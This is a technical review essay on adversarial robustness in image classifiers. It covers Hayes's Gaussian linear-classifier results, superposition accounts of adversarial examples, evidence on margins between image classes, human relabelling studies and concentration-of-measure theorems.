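A correct theorem about Gaussian data can still be a poor guide to how classifiers behave on photographs. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (Hayes, 2020) shows that a linear classifier on two Gaussian clouds can reach near-perfect clean accuracy even when it trains against an attacker strong enough to make the clouds swap places. By contrast, a deep network that trains on CIFAR-10 against a very strong attacker learns nothing. Hayes concludes that researchers should be cautious about studying adversarial training on such simple data.

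The striking contrast probably comes more from the linear classifier than from the Gaussian data. It also concerns only clean accuracy.

### Learning from data that look mislabelled

Hayes uses the usual two Gaussian clouds, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. Each coordinate x_j has mean yμ_j and standard deviation σ, with every μ_j positive. The linear classifier has a weight θ_j for each coordinate, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of ε.

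If μ = 1 and ε = 1.5, the attacker can move the plus cloud's centre from 1 to −0.5 and the minus cloud's from −1 to 0.5. At ε = 20 the centres move to −19 and 19, and almost every training point is on the wrong side. One would expect a classifier to learn nothing from such data, or to learn the labels backwards.

Hayes's proof uses the linear loss, −y θ·x. As before, the best attack shifts every coordinate against the sign of its weight, which here adds ε Σ|θ_j| to the loss. Gradient descent with step size η then updates each weight by the rule

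θ_j ← θ_j + η (y x_j − ε sign(θ_j)).

Because the average of y x_j is μ_j, a negative weight rises by η(ε + μ_j) on average, and a positive one changes by η(μ_j − ε). The weight grows without limit if ε is smaller than μ_j. If ε is larger, the weight oscillates around zero, with longer steps up than down.

With μ = 1, ε = 1.5 and η = 0.5, a weight that starts at a tiny positive value r goes through the cycle

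r → r − 0.25 → r + 1 → r + 0.75 → r + 0.5 → r + 0.25 → r.

Five of the six values are positive, so training that stops at a random moment is five times as likely to leave a positive weight as a negative one.

The class signal survives because the attacker reacts to the current weight. While the weight is positive, the attack makes the data look mislabelled. Once the weight turns negative, the same attack moves the plus points further to the plus side, so the labels look clearer than in the original data. Throughout, the data push the weight up and the attacker pushes it towards zero.

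The same reasoning gives the share of time that a weight spends above zero. An oscillating weight stays within bounds, so its steps must average to zero over a long run. The average of sign(θ_j) is then μ_j/ε, and the weight is positive for a share ½(1 + μ_j/ε) of the time, which is 5/6 for the cycle above.

### The accuracy figures

In one dimension, Hayes set μ and σ to 1 and ran 100,000 updates with a step size of 0.001, drawing a new point each time. At budgets up to 20, the weight was positive more often than negative. Test accuracy was 84.12% with no perturbation and 84.06% at a budget of 20, against a maximum of 84.13%.

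The second figure makes the result look more dependable than it is. A one-dimensional linear classifier of this kind has only two possible accuracies, 84.13% if its weight is positive and 15.87% if it is negative. The 84.06% therefore shows only that the weight was positive when Hayes measured it. At ε = 20 the weight is positive 52.5% of the time, so stopping at a random moment would give an average accuracy of 51.7%. Hayes does note that an accurate classifier becomes less likely as the budget grows.

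The effect is more reliable in 100 dimensions because the errors in different weights partly cancel. Hayes gave every coordinate a mean and variance of 1 and trained for 200 epochs on 100,000 points. The table compares the results for the linear loss with predictions from the update rule. The predictions for 100 dimensions assume that the weights oscillate independently and spend equal time in every part of their range.

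| Training budget ε | Time a weight is positive | Predicted accuracy, 1 dimension | Predicted accuracy, 100 dimensions | Hayes's result, 100 dimensions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 83.3% | 72.8% | about 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75.0% | 67.1% | about 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 62.5% | 58.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 53.4% | 89% | 80–90% |
| 20 | 52.5% | 51.7% | 73% | not tested |

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, gave similar results. With the hinge loss, accuracy at ε = 10 went from 0% around epoch 80 to 100% around epoch 175. So the classifier can still learn with a budget ten times the mean, but the result can depend heavily on when training ends.

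Hayes also states that any classifier with only positive weights achieves the lowest possible error. That is true in one dimension, but in more dimensions the relative sizes of the weights matter. As Shi and Ding show, a linear score has mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, so the accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). In two dimensions with means and standard deviations of 1, weights of 1 and 0.1 give 86.3% accuracy, while equal weights give 92.1%.

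Hayes's argument for the claim relies on the error vanishing as the number of dimensions grows, but this happens only if the weights are not too unequal. If each weight is half the one before, accuracy never exceeds 95.8% in any number of dimensions. The mistake has little effect on the experiments, where the weights all follow the same rule and have similar typical sizes.

### Accurate but not robust

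The linear classifier also fails by its own training objective. In one dimension, the average loss under attack is −μθ + ε|θ|, which is lowest at θ = 0 whenever ε exceeds μ. A weight of zero gives every input the same score, so it cannot separate the classes. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, proved the equivalent for linear classifiers with three or more classes. When the attack budget exceeds some threshold, the best weights are all zero. Hayes's weights stay near zero without converging to it because the step size is fixed. The classifier stays accurate because its answer depends only on the sign of the score, however small the score is.

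Hayes makes no claim about robustness, which is impossible at these budgets. The oscillation may even make the classifier easier to attack. At ε = 10 in 100 dimensions, the update rule gives weights whose average absolute value is about five times their mean, because many are negative. The attacker gains from every weight whatever its sign, so a budget of about 0.2 is enough to cancel the average score. Ordinary training on the same data produces nearly equal weights, and cancelling their average score takes a budget close to 1.

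Most of the theory in the earlier sections, including the theorems of Schmidt and colleagues and of Kumano, assumes smaller budgets than this. The results showing that more data can hurt do cover features weaker than the budget, but they concern the loss, which depends on the size of the weights as well as their signs. Hayes's example is therefore a warning about one range of budgets and one measure of success, and does not affect the main sample-size theorems.

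### The comparison with CIFAR-10

For the comparison with photographs, Hayes trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, against a ten-step PGD attack. At budgets of 127/255 and 255/255, accuracy on clean test images never rose above 10%, the rate for random guessing among ten classes.

An attacker with these budgets can remove nearly everything in the picture. At 127/255, the attacker can change every colour value to 127 or 128 out of 255, which leaves an almost uniform grey. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* points out that an attacker with a budget of half the full range or more can make all the pixels identical. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) describes a much smaller budget, 0.125 on CIFAR-10 (about 32/255), as large enough to change an image's true class, and training against it as impossible.

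Training at 32/255 is possible, though the results are poor. In the experiments for *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, networks that started from random weights made little progress at large budgets. But a network already robust at 8/255, trained for five more epochs at 32/255, reached 33% clean accuracy and 16% robust accuracy at the larger budget. The original failure was therefore at least partly one of optimisation. Liu and colleagues observed that under a large budget the gradients are small early in training, and the network stays near its random starting point. Hayes's linear classifier doesn't have this problem, because its steps remain just as large near zero.

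Hayes's comparison can't show which difference matters, because it changes the data, the model and the number of classes together. The loss and the step-size schedule may matter as well. Two further experiments would separate the main candidates:

- Train a small nonlinear network on Hayes's Gaussian data, with a budget above the class mean.
- Train Hayes's linear classifier on two CIFAR-10 classes, with a budget of 127/255.

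The update rule suggests that, if the pixel values are centred, the classifier in the second test should do about as well as a simple rule based on the difference between the two class means. The update does not require Gaussian data, because the distribution affects the average step only through the mean of y x_j. With centred pixels, the weights should therefore on average point roughly along that difference, though the classifier may need to average them over many steps to do as well as the simple rule. If it did as well, and the nonlinear network failed on the Gaussian clouds, the cause would be the model and not the data.

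The first experiment would need a strong attack during training, since PGD can miss the worst changes. On MNIST at a budget of 0.5, where robustness is impossible, *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* reports an apparent robust accuracy of 80%. Stronger attacks reduced it to between 14% and 20%.

### Modelling the network instead of the data

If the model matters this much, a theory of adversarial examples may need to describe what happens inside a network. The finding that trained networks are brittle on data where the optimal rule is robust also suggests this. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, is a major cause of adversarial examples, and perhaps the main one.

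In this account, each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activations. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles, so 100 features must overlap. On ordinary inputs, few features are active at once, and the network can suppress the small interference between them. An attacker can activate many overlapping features slightly, so that their effects on one target add up. If 100 directions of equal length are spread as evenly as possible over 20 dimensions, the most efficient attack moves the reading of one feature √5 (about 2.2) times as far as changing that feature alone would.

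*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced the idea and reported that vulnerability more than triples as superposition forms. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment with a toy network trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. The network represents more features when they are rarer in the training data. Across 30 networks trained at different levels of rarity, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, with a correlation of about 0.99 for attacks like those in the 2022 work. Under gradient attacks, however, it dipped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability.

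The properties of the data still matter in this toy network. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave it 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of rarity tested, including two at which ordinary training kept all 100 features, much as the best robust rule for a Gaussian mixture ignores features weaker than an ℓ∞ budget. But the toy network's result was almost inevitable, because the budget was roughly five times the largest value a weak feature could take. It was set to a tenth of the average input length, which the strong features dominate.

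### Evidence from image models

The true features in an image network are unknown, so researchers estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. Gorton and Lewis applied one to ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet and found that it rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks increased the number of active dictionary entries in the last stage from 126 to 351.

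Both findings fit the theory, but neither shows that superposition made the networks vulnerable. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect. The activations of robust networks might also be easier to reconstruct because they contain less detail about the image. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that this proxy for superposition has untested confounds.

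*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) used another measure and got a different result. It estimated the number of features from how evenly activity is spread over the dictionary. Adversarial training raised the estimate to as much as twice its original value on two-class tasks and lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the estimate fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce superposition fairly consistently.

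Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They invented a task in which each input contains separate evidence for every class, and the true label is the class with the most total evidence. They could recompute the true label after any attack, as one can with a Gaussian mixture. A linear network with fewer hidden dimensions than classes was easy to fool. When the network had as many hidden dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. A network that wide can reproduce the labelling rule, so any change that alters its answer also alters the true label.

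*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports experiments on vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. The overlap between class directions predicted how an attack would affect classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. Adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the width changed. Reducing the overlap between classes in the last layer therefore didn't make these image classifiers robust, although features may still interfere in earlier layers.

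Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability. The Gaussian examples support the claim that it is not necessary, because the most accurate rule for the two-feature mixture is easy to attack even though it has no hidden neurons for features to share.

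## Whether image classes are separated by a margin

Most studies of image classifiers assume that classes of photographs are separated by a margin, as in a truncated Gaussian mixture, so that no change within the perturbation budget alters what the picture shows. Under that assumption, a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust, and none exists yet because training has failed to produce one. Some of the measured robust error is unavoidable if the assumption is false.

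The best evidence for a margin comes from *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020), which reports that the distance between differently labelled images in four standard datasets is at least three times the usual perturbation budget. This evidence is weak because sampled points can be far apart even when the gap between classes is small. In the truncated mixture, points are hundreds of units apart, but the gap between the classes is only 0.05 wide. Experiments in which people relabel altered images are more direct, and they show that some changes within commonly used budgets alter the label.

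### Distances between labelled images

For every training and test image in each dataset, Yang and colleagues found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance in the ℓ∞ norm. Restricted ImageNet contains photographs from some of ImageNet's classes.

| Collection | Usual budget | Closest pair, both in training set | Closest pair, test and training | Training distance divided by budget |
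| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 36 |

A few images are exceptions. Among its 73,257 training images, SVHN has one picture that appears twice under different labels and one very noisy picture. The table leaves out these three images. Restricted ImageNet has three such pairs of duplicates and two very noisy pictures.

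Yang and colleagues then prove that separated classes allow a robust classifier. If every possible image of one class is at least 2r from every possible image of any other, a classifier can give each input the label of the nearest class. Changing an image by less than r won't change its label, because the image is still within r of its own class and more than r from all the others. For CIFAR-10, a separation of 0.212 would allow changes of up to 0.106, more than three times the usual limit.

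Yang and colleagues use this result to challenge theoretical examples in which accuracy and robustness conflict. The example in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* combines one feature that usually matches the label with many weak Gaussian features. They object that Gaussian classes always overlap, whereas real image classes appear to be separate.

If the data allow a robust classifier, networks must lack robustness because of how they are trained. One CIFAR-10 network was 43 percentage points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, cut this gap to 26 points and raised robust test accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3%. So training methods can improve, but this result doesn't tell us how much robustness the data allow.

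### Samples far apart, classes close together

The theorem applies to every image a source could produce, but the measurements cover only the images in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this difference but argue that images close to another class must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets.

The 500-dimensional mixture that Werpachowski and colleagues used as a testbed shows how this argument can fail. Half of all its points lie within an ℓ2 distance of 15 from the true boundary. An attacker who can move each point by up to 50 can make the two classes practically indistinguishable, so no classifier could do much better than guessing. Yet two points are typically about 707 apart, whether or not they share a label, and among 10,000 points, the closest pair with different labels should be about 590 apart. In the ℓ∞ norm, which Yang and colleagues used, the closest such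 pair should be about 67 apart. Anyone who estimated r from the ℓ2 distances in this sample would wrongly conclude that some classifier can resist ℓ2 changes of up to 295.

A fresh test set wouldn't reveal the problem, because its points would be just as far from the training points. Close pairs are extremely rare in this distribution, even though many points lie near the boundary. Two points on opposite sides of it are far apart because they differ in the other 499 coordinates, which don't affect the label.

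For the same reason, the classifier in the theorem is hard to build from a sample. The natural substitute is to give each new point the label of the nearest training point, but with 10,000 training points from this mixture, that would be right only about 55% of the time.

### Fewer underlying dimensions

The objection is weaker if images vary in only a few independent ways, because fewer irrelevant differences then separate the samples and a large collection covers the space more densely. The table shows how the testbed would change with fewer coordinates but the same spread in each, the same gap of 0.05 and the same 10,000 points.

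| Coordinates | Closest pair with different labels (ℓ2) | Distance divided by gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.2 | 4 |
| 10 | about 16 | 300 |
| 500 | about 590 | 12,000 |

The sample gives a fair estimate of the margin in two dimensions, but in ten the estimate is off by a factor of 300, and finding a pair only 0.1 apart would take more than 10¹⁶ points. Richardson and Weiss used ten underlying dimensions for each cloud in their model of faces. Low-dimensional structure therefore makes the argument work only if the number of dimensions is very small, or if the true margin is not much narrower than the distances between samples.

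Photographs may well satisfy the second condition. The testbed's boundary runs through the densest part of the cloud by design, and nothing suggests that the boundary between cats and ships runs through a dense region of images. The counterexample shows only that the measured distances can't determine whether photographs satisfy the condition.

### Digits that people relabel

A more direct test is to alter images within a budget and ask people what they see. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) did this with MNIST in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each of 100 digits, their program slightly shifted and rotated training digits from other classes, picked the closest match, and used it as a guide for altering the original. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched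 digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

| ℓ∞ budget | Label changed, automatic | Label changed, by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People agreed almost perfectly on the untouched digits, so careless labelling can't explain these figures. The success rate also depends heavily on the skill of whoever makes the alterations. In an earlier study, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), people agreed that 14 altered digits had changed label and that 74 had not.

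The closest training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, so by the reasoning of Yang and colleagues a classifier should be able to withstand any change below 0.368, about half that distance. Yet a change of 0.3 made at least a fifth of the digits look like something else. Both results can be correct. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white, and Tramèr and colleagues point out that even an infinitely large collection of such digits might not contain their altered ones. A wide gap may separate the classes in the data, but people also label images that fall inside that gap, and their labels don't necessarily change at the midpoint.

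A classifier can therefore be robust by the usual definition and still be wrong. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network proven to have at least 87% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4. As expected, it gave the original label to 96% of the automatically altered digits, but it agreed with people on only 63% of them, and on 12% of the digits altered by hand.

Such a network can do well on MNIST because the dataset contains clues that are robust but irrelevant. For example, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, and still helps after changes of 0.4, but a person wouldn't use it to recognise one.

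These budgets are larger than the 0.1 that Yang and colleagues list for MNIST, and Tramèr and colleagues didn't ask people about changes that small. The results show that we can't infer a safe budget from the distances between samples, but they don't show that 0.1 is unsafe.

### Relabelling CIFAR-10

*Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) cites a user study suggesting that the classes of photographs in CIFAR-10 have no margin between them at ℓ∞ changes of about 0.1, three times the usual budget. The paper describes the question as open for the budgets that researchers normally use.

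The relabelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues covers the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the team's best classifier. An image counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images, 7.3% of the whole test set, were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the classifier. Removing the 727 images raised the classifier's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

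Three raters from the research team provide only weak support for a precise figure. They also misread more than a tenth of the same images before the attack, so the attack didn't cause all of the confusion. But the attack was designed to fool a classifier, not a person. One designed to change the true label, like the attack Tramèr and colleagues used on digits, would probably produce more such changes, including among the 7,371 images the raters never saw.

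The margin around some CIFAR-10 photographs is less than 0.031, even though the closest pair of images with different labels in the collection is 0.212 apart. For most CIFAR-10 images, the assumption that perturbations of up to 0.031 do not change an image's correct label still seems to hold.

### Uncertain labels

Every point in the truncated mixture has a definite label, but some photographs do not, even before an attack. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) cites CIFAR-10H, a relabelling project in which people's labels could be uncertain for over a third of CIFAR-10 images.

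Uncertainty limits robust accuracy in two ways. If 30% of people would call an image a dog and 70% a cat, no classifier can match a randomly chosen person's label more than 70% of the time. A robust classifier must also give the same answer throughout the neighbourhood of each image, so an ambiguous region lowers its accuracy on nearby images that are clear.

A margin can exist even when labels are uncertain. Suggala and colleagues give an example with two squares in a plane, separated by a gap 2 units wide. Points in the right-hand square have the label "plus" with probability 70%, and points in the left-hand square with probability 30%. The best guess at the label still doesn't change within 1 unit of any data point. In their experiment, robust training at budgets up to 1 kept the clean error at its minimum of 30%. Larger budgets could raise it.

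The CIFAR-10H figure would therefore be evidence against a margin only if the uncertain images lay between the classes, where a small change to an image could change the label most people choose. The overall count doesn't measure where these images lie, and it includes images on which nearly everyone agreed, since a single dissenting vote is enough to make a label uncertain.

### Holding the true label fixed

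The usual robust error also counts attacks that change the true label. Suggala and colleagues propose to exclude them. They compare a classifier f with a reference classifier g, which for photographs would be a person, and define adversarial risk as the average over inputs x of

max { 1[f(x + δ) ≠ g(x)] − 1[f(x) ≠ g(x)] },

where the maximum covers only changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and g(x + δ) = g(x), and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second term leaves out mistakes that f was already making.

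If the reference is the Bayes-optimal rule, that rule has zero adversarial risk, and accuracy and robustness no longer conflict. For the two overlapping clouds with centres 3 standard deviations from the boundary and an ℓ2 budget of 1, the optimal rule has a robust error of 2.3% under the usual definition, but only its clean error of 0.13% remains under the new one.

Under this definition, any rule chosen as the reference has no adversarial risk. Richardson and Weiss found that the optimal rule for their asymmetric faces changes its answer after an almost invisible alteration. That rule would still have no adversarial risk if it were the reference, but it is very vulnerable when a person is the reference. For Gaussian data one can simply choose the reference, but for photographs the choice largely determines the result.

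Suggala and colleagues also show that attacks can succeed without changing the label when the data are low-dimensional. If only k of d coordinates vary in the training data, gradient descent never adjusts a linear classifier's weights on the other d − k, so these keep their random starting values. An attacker can exploit these weights without changing the coordinates that determine the label. The classifier can be as accurate as possible on ordinary data and still have an adversarial risk of at least 95% under ℓ∞ perturbations whose maximum size shrinks like 1/√(d − k).

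### Label-preserving attacks on a linear classifier

In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) calculated exactly how much it matters, in a simple case, to restrict attacks to changes that preserve the true label. The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, one flat boundary determines the true labels, and another determines the model's predictions. They allow only changes parallel to the true boundary, which can't alter the true label. If θ is the angle between the two boundaries, a restricted attack with ℓ2 budget ε produces the same error as an unrestricted attack with budget ε sin θ.

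The testbed of Werpachowski and colleagues closely fits this description, because it is practically one round cloud with a slit through the middle. At a budget of 10, the formula gives these errors:

| Angle between the boundaries | Clean error | Error under parallel changes | Error under any change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90° | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 60° | 33% | 50% | 52% |
| 26° | 14% | 23% | 37% |
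| 0° | 0% | 0% | 35% |

The usual robust error is nearly the same for a perfect classifier and one that misclassifies 14% of clean points. A perfect classifier has a robust error of 35% because 35% of points lie within a distance of 10 from the true boundary, where an attacker can change their true class. Its error under the restricted measure is zero.

An attack that can only move a point parallel to the boundary is more restricted than one that only has to preserve the label, since a point can move towards the boundary without crossing it. The true error under label-preserving attacks therefore lies between the values in the last two columns.

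Vilucchio and colleagues also prove that if the attack budget is a fixed fraction of the typical input length, the share of points with a label-preserving attack approaches 100% as the dimension grows. The only exception is a model that matches the true boundary perfectly, which no finite amount of data per dimension can achieve in their setting. So excluding attacks that change the true label reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

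The choice of measure can even reverse a conclusion. In a second model, increasing the number of features available to the classifier over a moderate range slightly raised the usual robust error but lowered the error under label-preserving attacks.

Zhang and Sun study a looser definition, in which an input counts as robust if at most a fraction κ of random changes to it alter the classifier's answer. This is much easier to meet in high dimensions. For the two 500-dimensional clouds from the first section, with centres 3 standard deviations from the boundary, a worst-case change of length 3 raises the error to 50%. With random changes of the same length and κ = 10%, the error is only 0.23%. This definition may suit accidental noise, but it is of little use for judging robustness to an attacker who can choose the direction.

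### Who checks the label

The budgets that worked in the testbed, from 10 to 50, are hundreds of times the width of the gap between the classes. They would still look safe by the standard of Yang and colleagues, because even 50 is less than a tenth of the distance between the closest differently labelled points. The labels stay the same only because the attack cancels any move that would change one, and image studies have no such check.

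Applying the testbed's check to photographs would require people to judge the images. Checking every step of a 100-step attack on 10,000 images would take a million judgements, and checking only the final images, as Bartoldson and colleagues did, comes too late to guide the attack. A distance measure under which images with the same label are always closer together than images with different labels could in theory replace the human judges, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task.

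Werpachowski and colleagues note that their method can tolerate some label changes, but that these add an error term. This term could easily affect the result. Suppose an attack changes the true label of 3% of test images, the model correctly switches to the new label each time, and the evaluator counts each case as half a mistake. The weighted estimate is then 1.5 percentage points too high. With 10,000 test images, a difference of that size can be enough for the test to indicate overfitting in a model that has never seen those images.

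## Whether photographs share the geometry of high-dimensional Gaussian data

In 2018, several groups proved that on some kinds of high-dimensional data, any classifier with even a small clean error makes mistakes close to most inputs. If photographs had the same geometry, no training method could make an image classifier robust without first removing almost all of its ordinary errors. Measurements on CIFAR-10 don't support that premise. At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the most robust trained model has a robust error 18 percentage points higher than its clean error, and the geometry of the data accounts for at most about one of those points.

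Photographs might still resemble Gaussian data in a weaker sense. The errors of simple models often depend only on the class means and covariances, which a Gaussian can match. But two data sources can have the same means, covariances and clean error yet allow very different robust errors.

### Errors close to most points

Concentration of measure is the high-dimensional effect by which most points lie close to the edge of any set that is not very small. For a spherical Gaussian cloud with standard deviation σ, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives the exact distances. Suppose a classifier is wrong on a set of inputs with probability p. The share of points within a distance r of that set is at least

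Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This share reaches one half at

r = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − p).

The bound holds for an error set of any shape and is exact for a half-space. The two clouds in the first section are the half-space case, where a clean error of 0.13% means that half of each cloud lies within 3σ of a misclassified point.

If p is 1%, half of all points lie within 2.33σ of an error. A typical point is σ√d from the centre of the cloud, or 55.4σ in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph. A change of about 4% of that distance is therefore enough to fool the classifier on half of all inputs.

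| Clean error | Half of all points lie within | Share of typical length, d = 3,072 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 2.33σ | 4.2% |
| 0.1% | 3.09σ | 5.6% |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 8.6% |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 10.8% |

Cutting the classifier's error rate ten-thousandfold, from 1% to one in a million, only doubles the distance. This is the best argument that high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable in practice. It doesn't apply to a classifier with no errors, since an attack here succeeds only if the classifier gets the altered input's own true label wrong.

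### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the argument on data with known labels. Their points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and each point is labelled by the sphere it lies on. Each coordinate of a point on the inner sphere is almost Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√500, so the bound above applies with that value of σ.

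"Adversarial Spheres" describes a network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points from two concentric spheres. The network classified 20 million new points, 10 million from each sphere, without error. A version of PGD still found errors. It restores the point's original length after each step, so the altered point stays on its own sphere and its true label can't change. On the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error the attack found was 0.18, while the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

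Zero errors in 10 million points implies that the error rate is probably below 3 in 10 million. At that rate, the bound allows an average distance of about 0.22, so geometry accounts for most, but perhaps not all, of the network's fragility. Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs and recorded them at several stages of training. Whenever a network made enough errors to measure, its average distance to an error was close to the largest the bound allows.

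Another experiment shows that adversarial examples on the spheres are avoidable. It used a network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, described by 500 numbers, one for each axis. The network makes no errors if all 500 numbers lie between 0.59 and 1. After training on 50 million points, they all did, so the network had no adversarial examples. After training on one million points, 325 of the numbers were outside the range. The estimated error rate was still only about 10⁻²⁰, because the deviations on different axes mostly cancel for a random point, but an attacker can still find errors by choosing points along axes where the deviations don't cancel.

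Gilmer and colleagues started the network from an error-free solution and kept training it. The average loss continued to fall, but adversarial examples reappeared within 1,000 steps. Greater confidence on typical points lowers the loss, and training increased that confidence by distorting parts of the boundary that random points almost never reach.

*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that uses distances between points to build a nearly perfect robust classifier for the same spheres from a modest amount of data. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. These distances are predictable because of concentration of measure, which also brings errors close to most points. Here, the same effect makes a robust classifier easy to build.

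### General theorems and their assumptions

Three theorems from 2018 extend the argument beyond spheres. Each needs an assumption about where images come from.

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a smooth generator makes images from d independent Gaussian numbers. Smooth here means that a change of length r in those numbers changes the image by at most Lr, for some constant L. If no class contains more than half of the images, then for any classifier, the share of images whose label a change of length η can alter is at least

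1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2).

For η = 2L, this is 83%. If the images are scaled to have the same average length as their Gaussian inputs, that length is about √d, so changes of length 2L are small by comparison when d is large and L is not.

Unlike the bound for error sets, this theorem covers any change in the classifier's answer, so it applies even to a classifier with no errors. It also applies to people. Fawzi and colleagues point out that if human vision does withstand small changes, then natural images can't come from a smooth, high-dimensional generator. The theorem's assumption about images therefore conflicts with the usual reason for caring about adversarial examples, which is that they don't fool people.

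The table compares the theorem's limit with real networks, using a generator with d = 100 trained on CIFAR-10. Each value is the size of the change needed to alter the answer for a quarter of the images, as a share of the average length of an image vector.

| What the attacker changes | Limit for any classifier | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The generator's 100 inputs | 1.6% | 0.30% | 0.36% |
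| The image, staying within what the generator can produce | 10% | 0.59% | 0.83% |
| The image, in any way | 10% | 0.02% | 0.20% |

The adversarially trained network falls short of the limit for unrestricted changes by a factor of 50. Part of that gap may come from the estimate of L, which Fawzi and colleagues consider conservative. The limit for the generator's inputs doesn't involve L, and the network falls short of that limit by a factor of only about four.

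Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, make no assumption about a generator. They treat images as points in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and assume that the density of each class has a finite maximum U, where 1 is the density of points spread evenly over the whole cube. For any class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, the share of points that are misclassified or have an adversarial example within an ℓ2 distance ε is at least

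1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

With U = 10 and ε = 1, this is 99.7%, even though opposite corners of the CIFAR-10 cube are 55 apart. But U can be enormous. If the images in a class use only half of the range of each of the 3,072 colour values, and fill that smaller cube evenly, then U is 2³⁰⁷² and the theorem guarantees nothing for changes shorter than about 18, which is 37 times the usual ℓ2 budget. Photographs are much more tightly clustered than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values.

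The theorem is even weaker for ℓ∞ attacks. The most favourable case for the attacker is labelled random noise, with each of ten classes evenly filling a tenth of the cube. Even then, at a budget of 8/255, the sharper version of the bound that Shafahi and colleagues give for this norm guarantees a robust error of only 13%.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether dimension itself matters by enlarging MNIST digits so that each pixel became a square block of identical pixels. They proved that enlarging the digits by a factor of b multiplies the ℓ2 change needed to fool the best possible classifier by b. The ℓ2 norm of the image also grows by a factor of b, so the change needed stays the same relative to the image. Networks were far easier to fool on CIFAR-10 photographs than on digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, although the two have nearly the same number of dimensions (3,072 and 3,136).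 Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to the complexity of the images. They call the question in their title, "Are adversarial examples inevitable?", "ill-posed" because the limit on robustness depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm used to measure the change.

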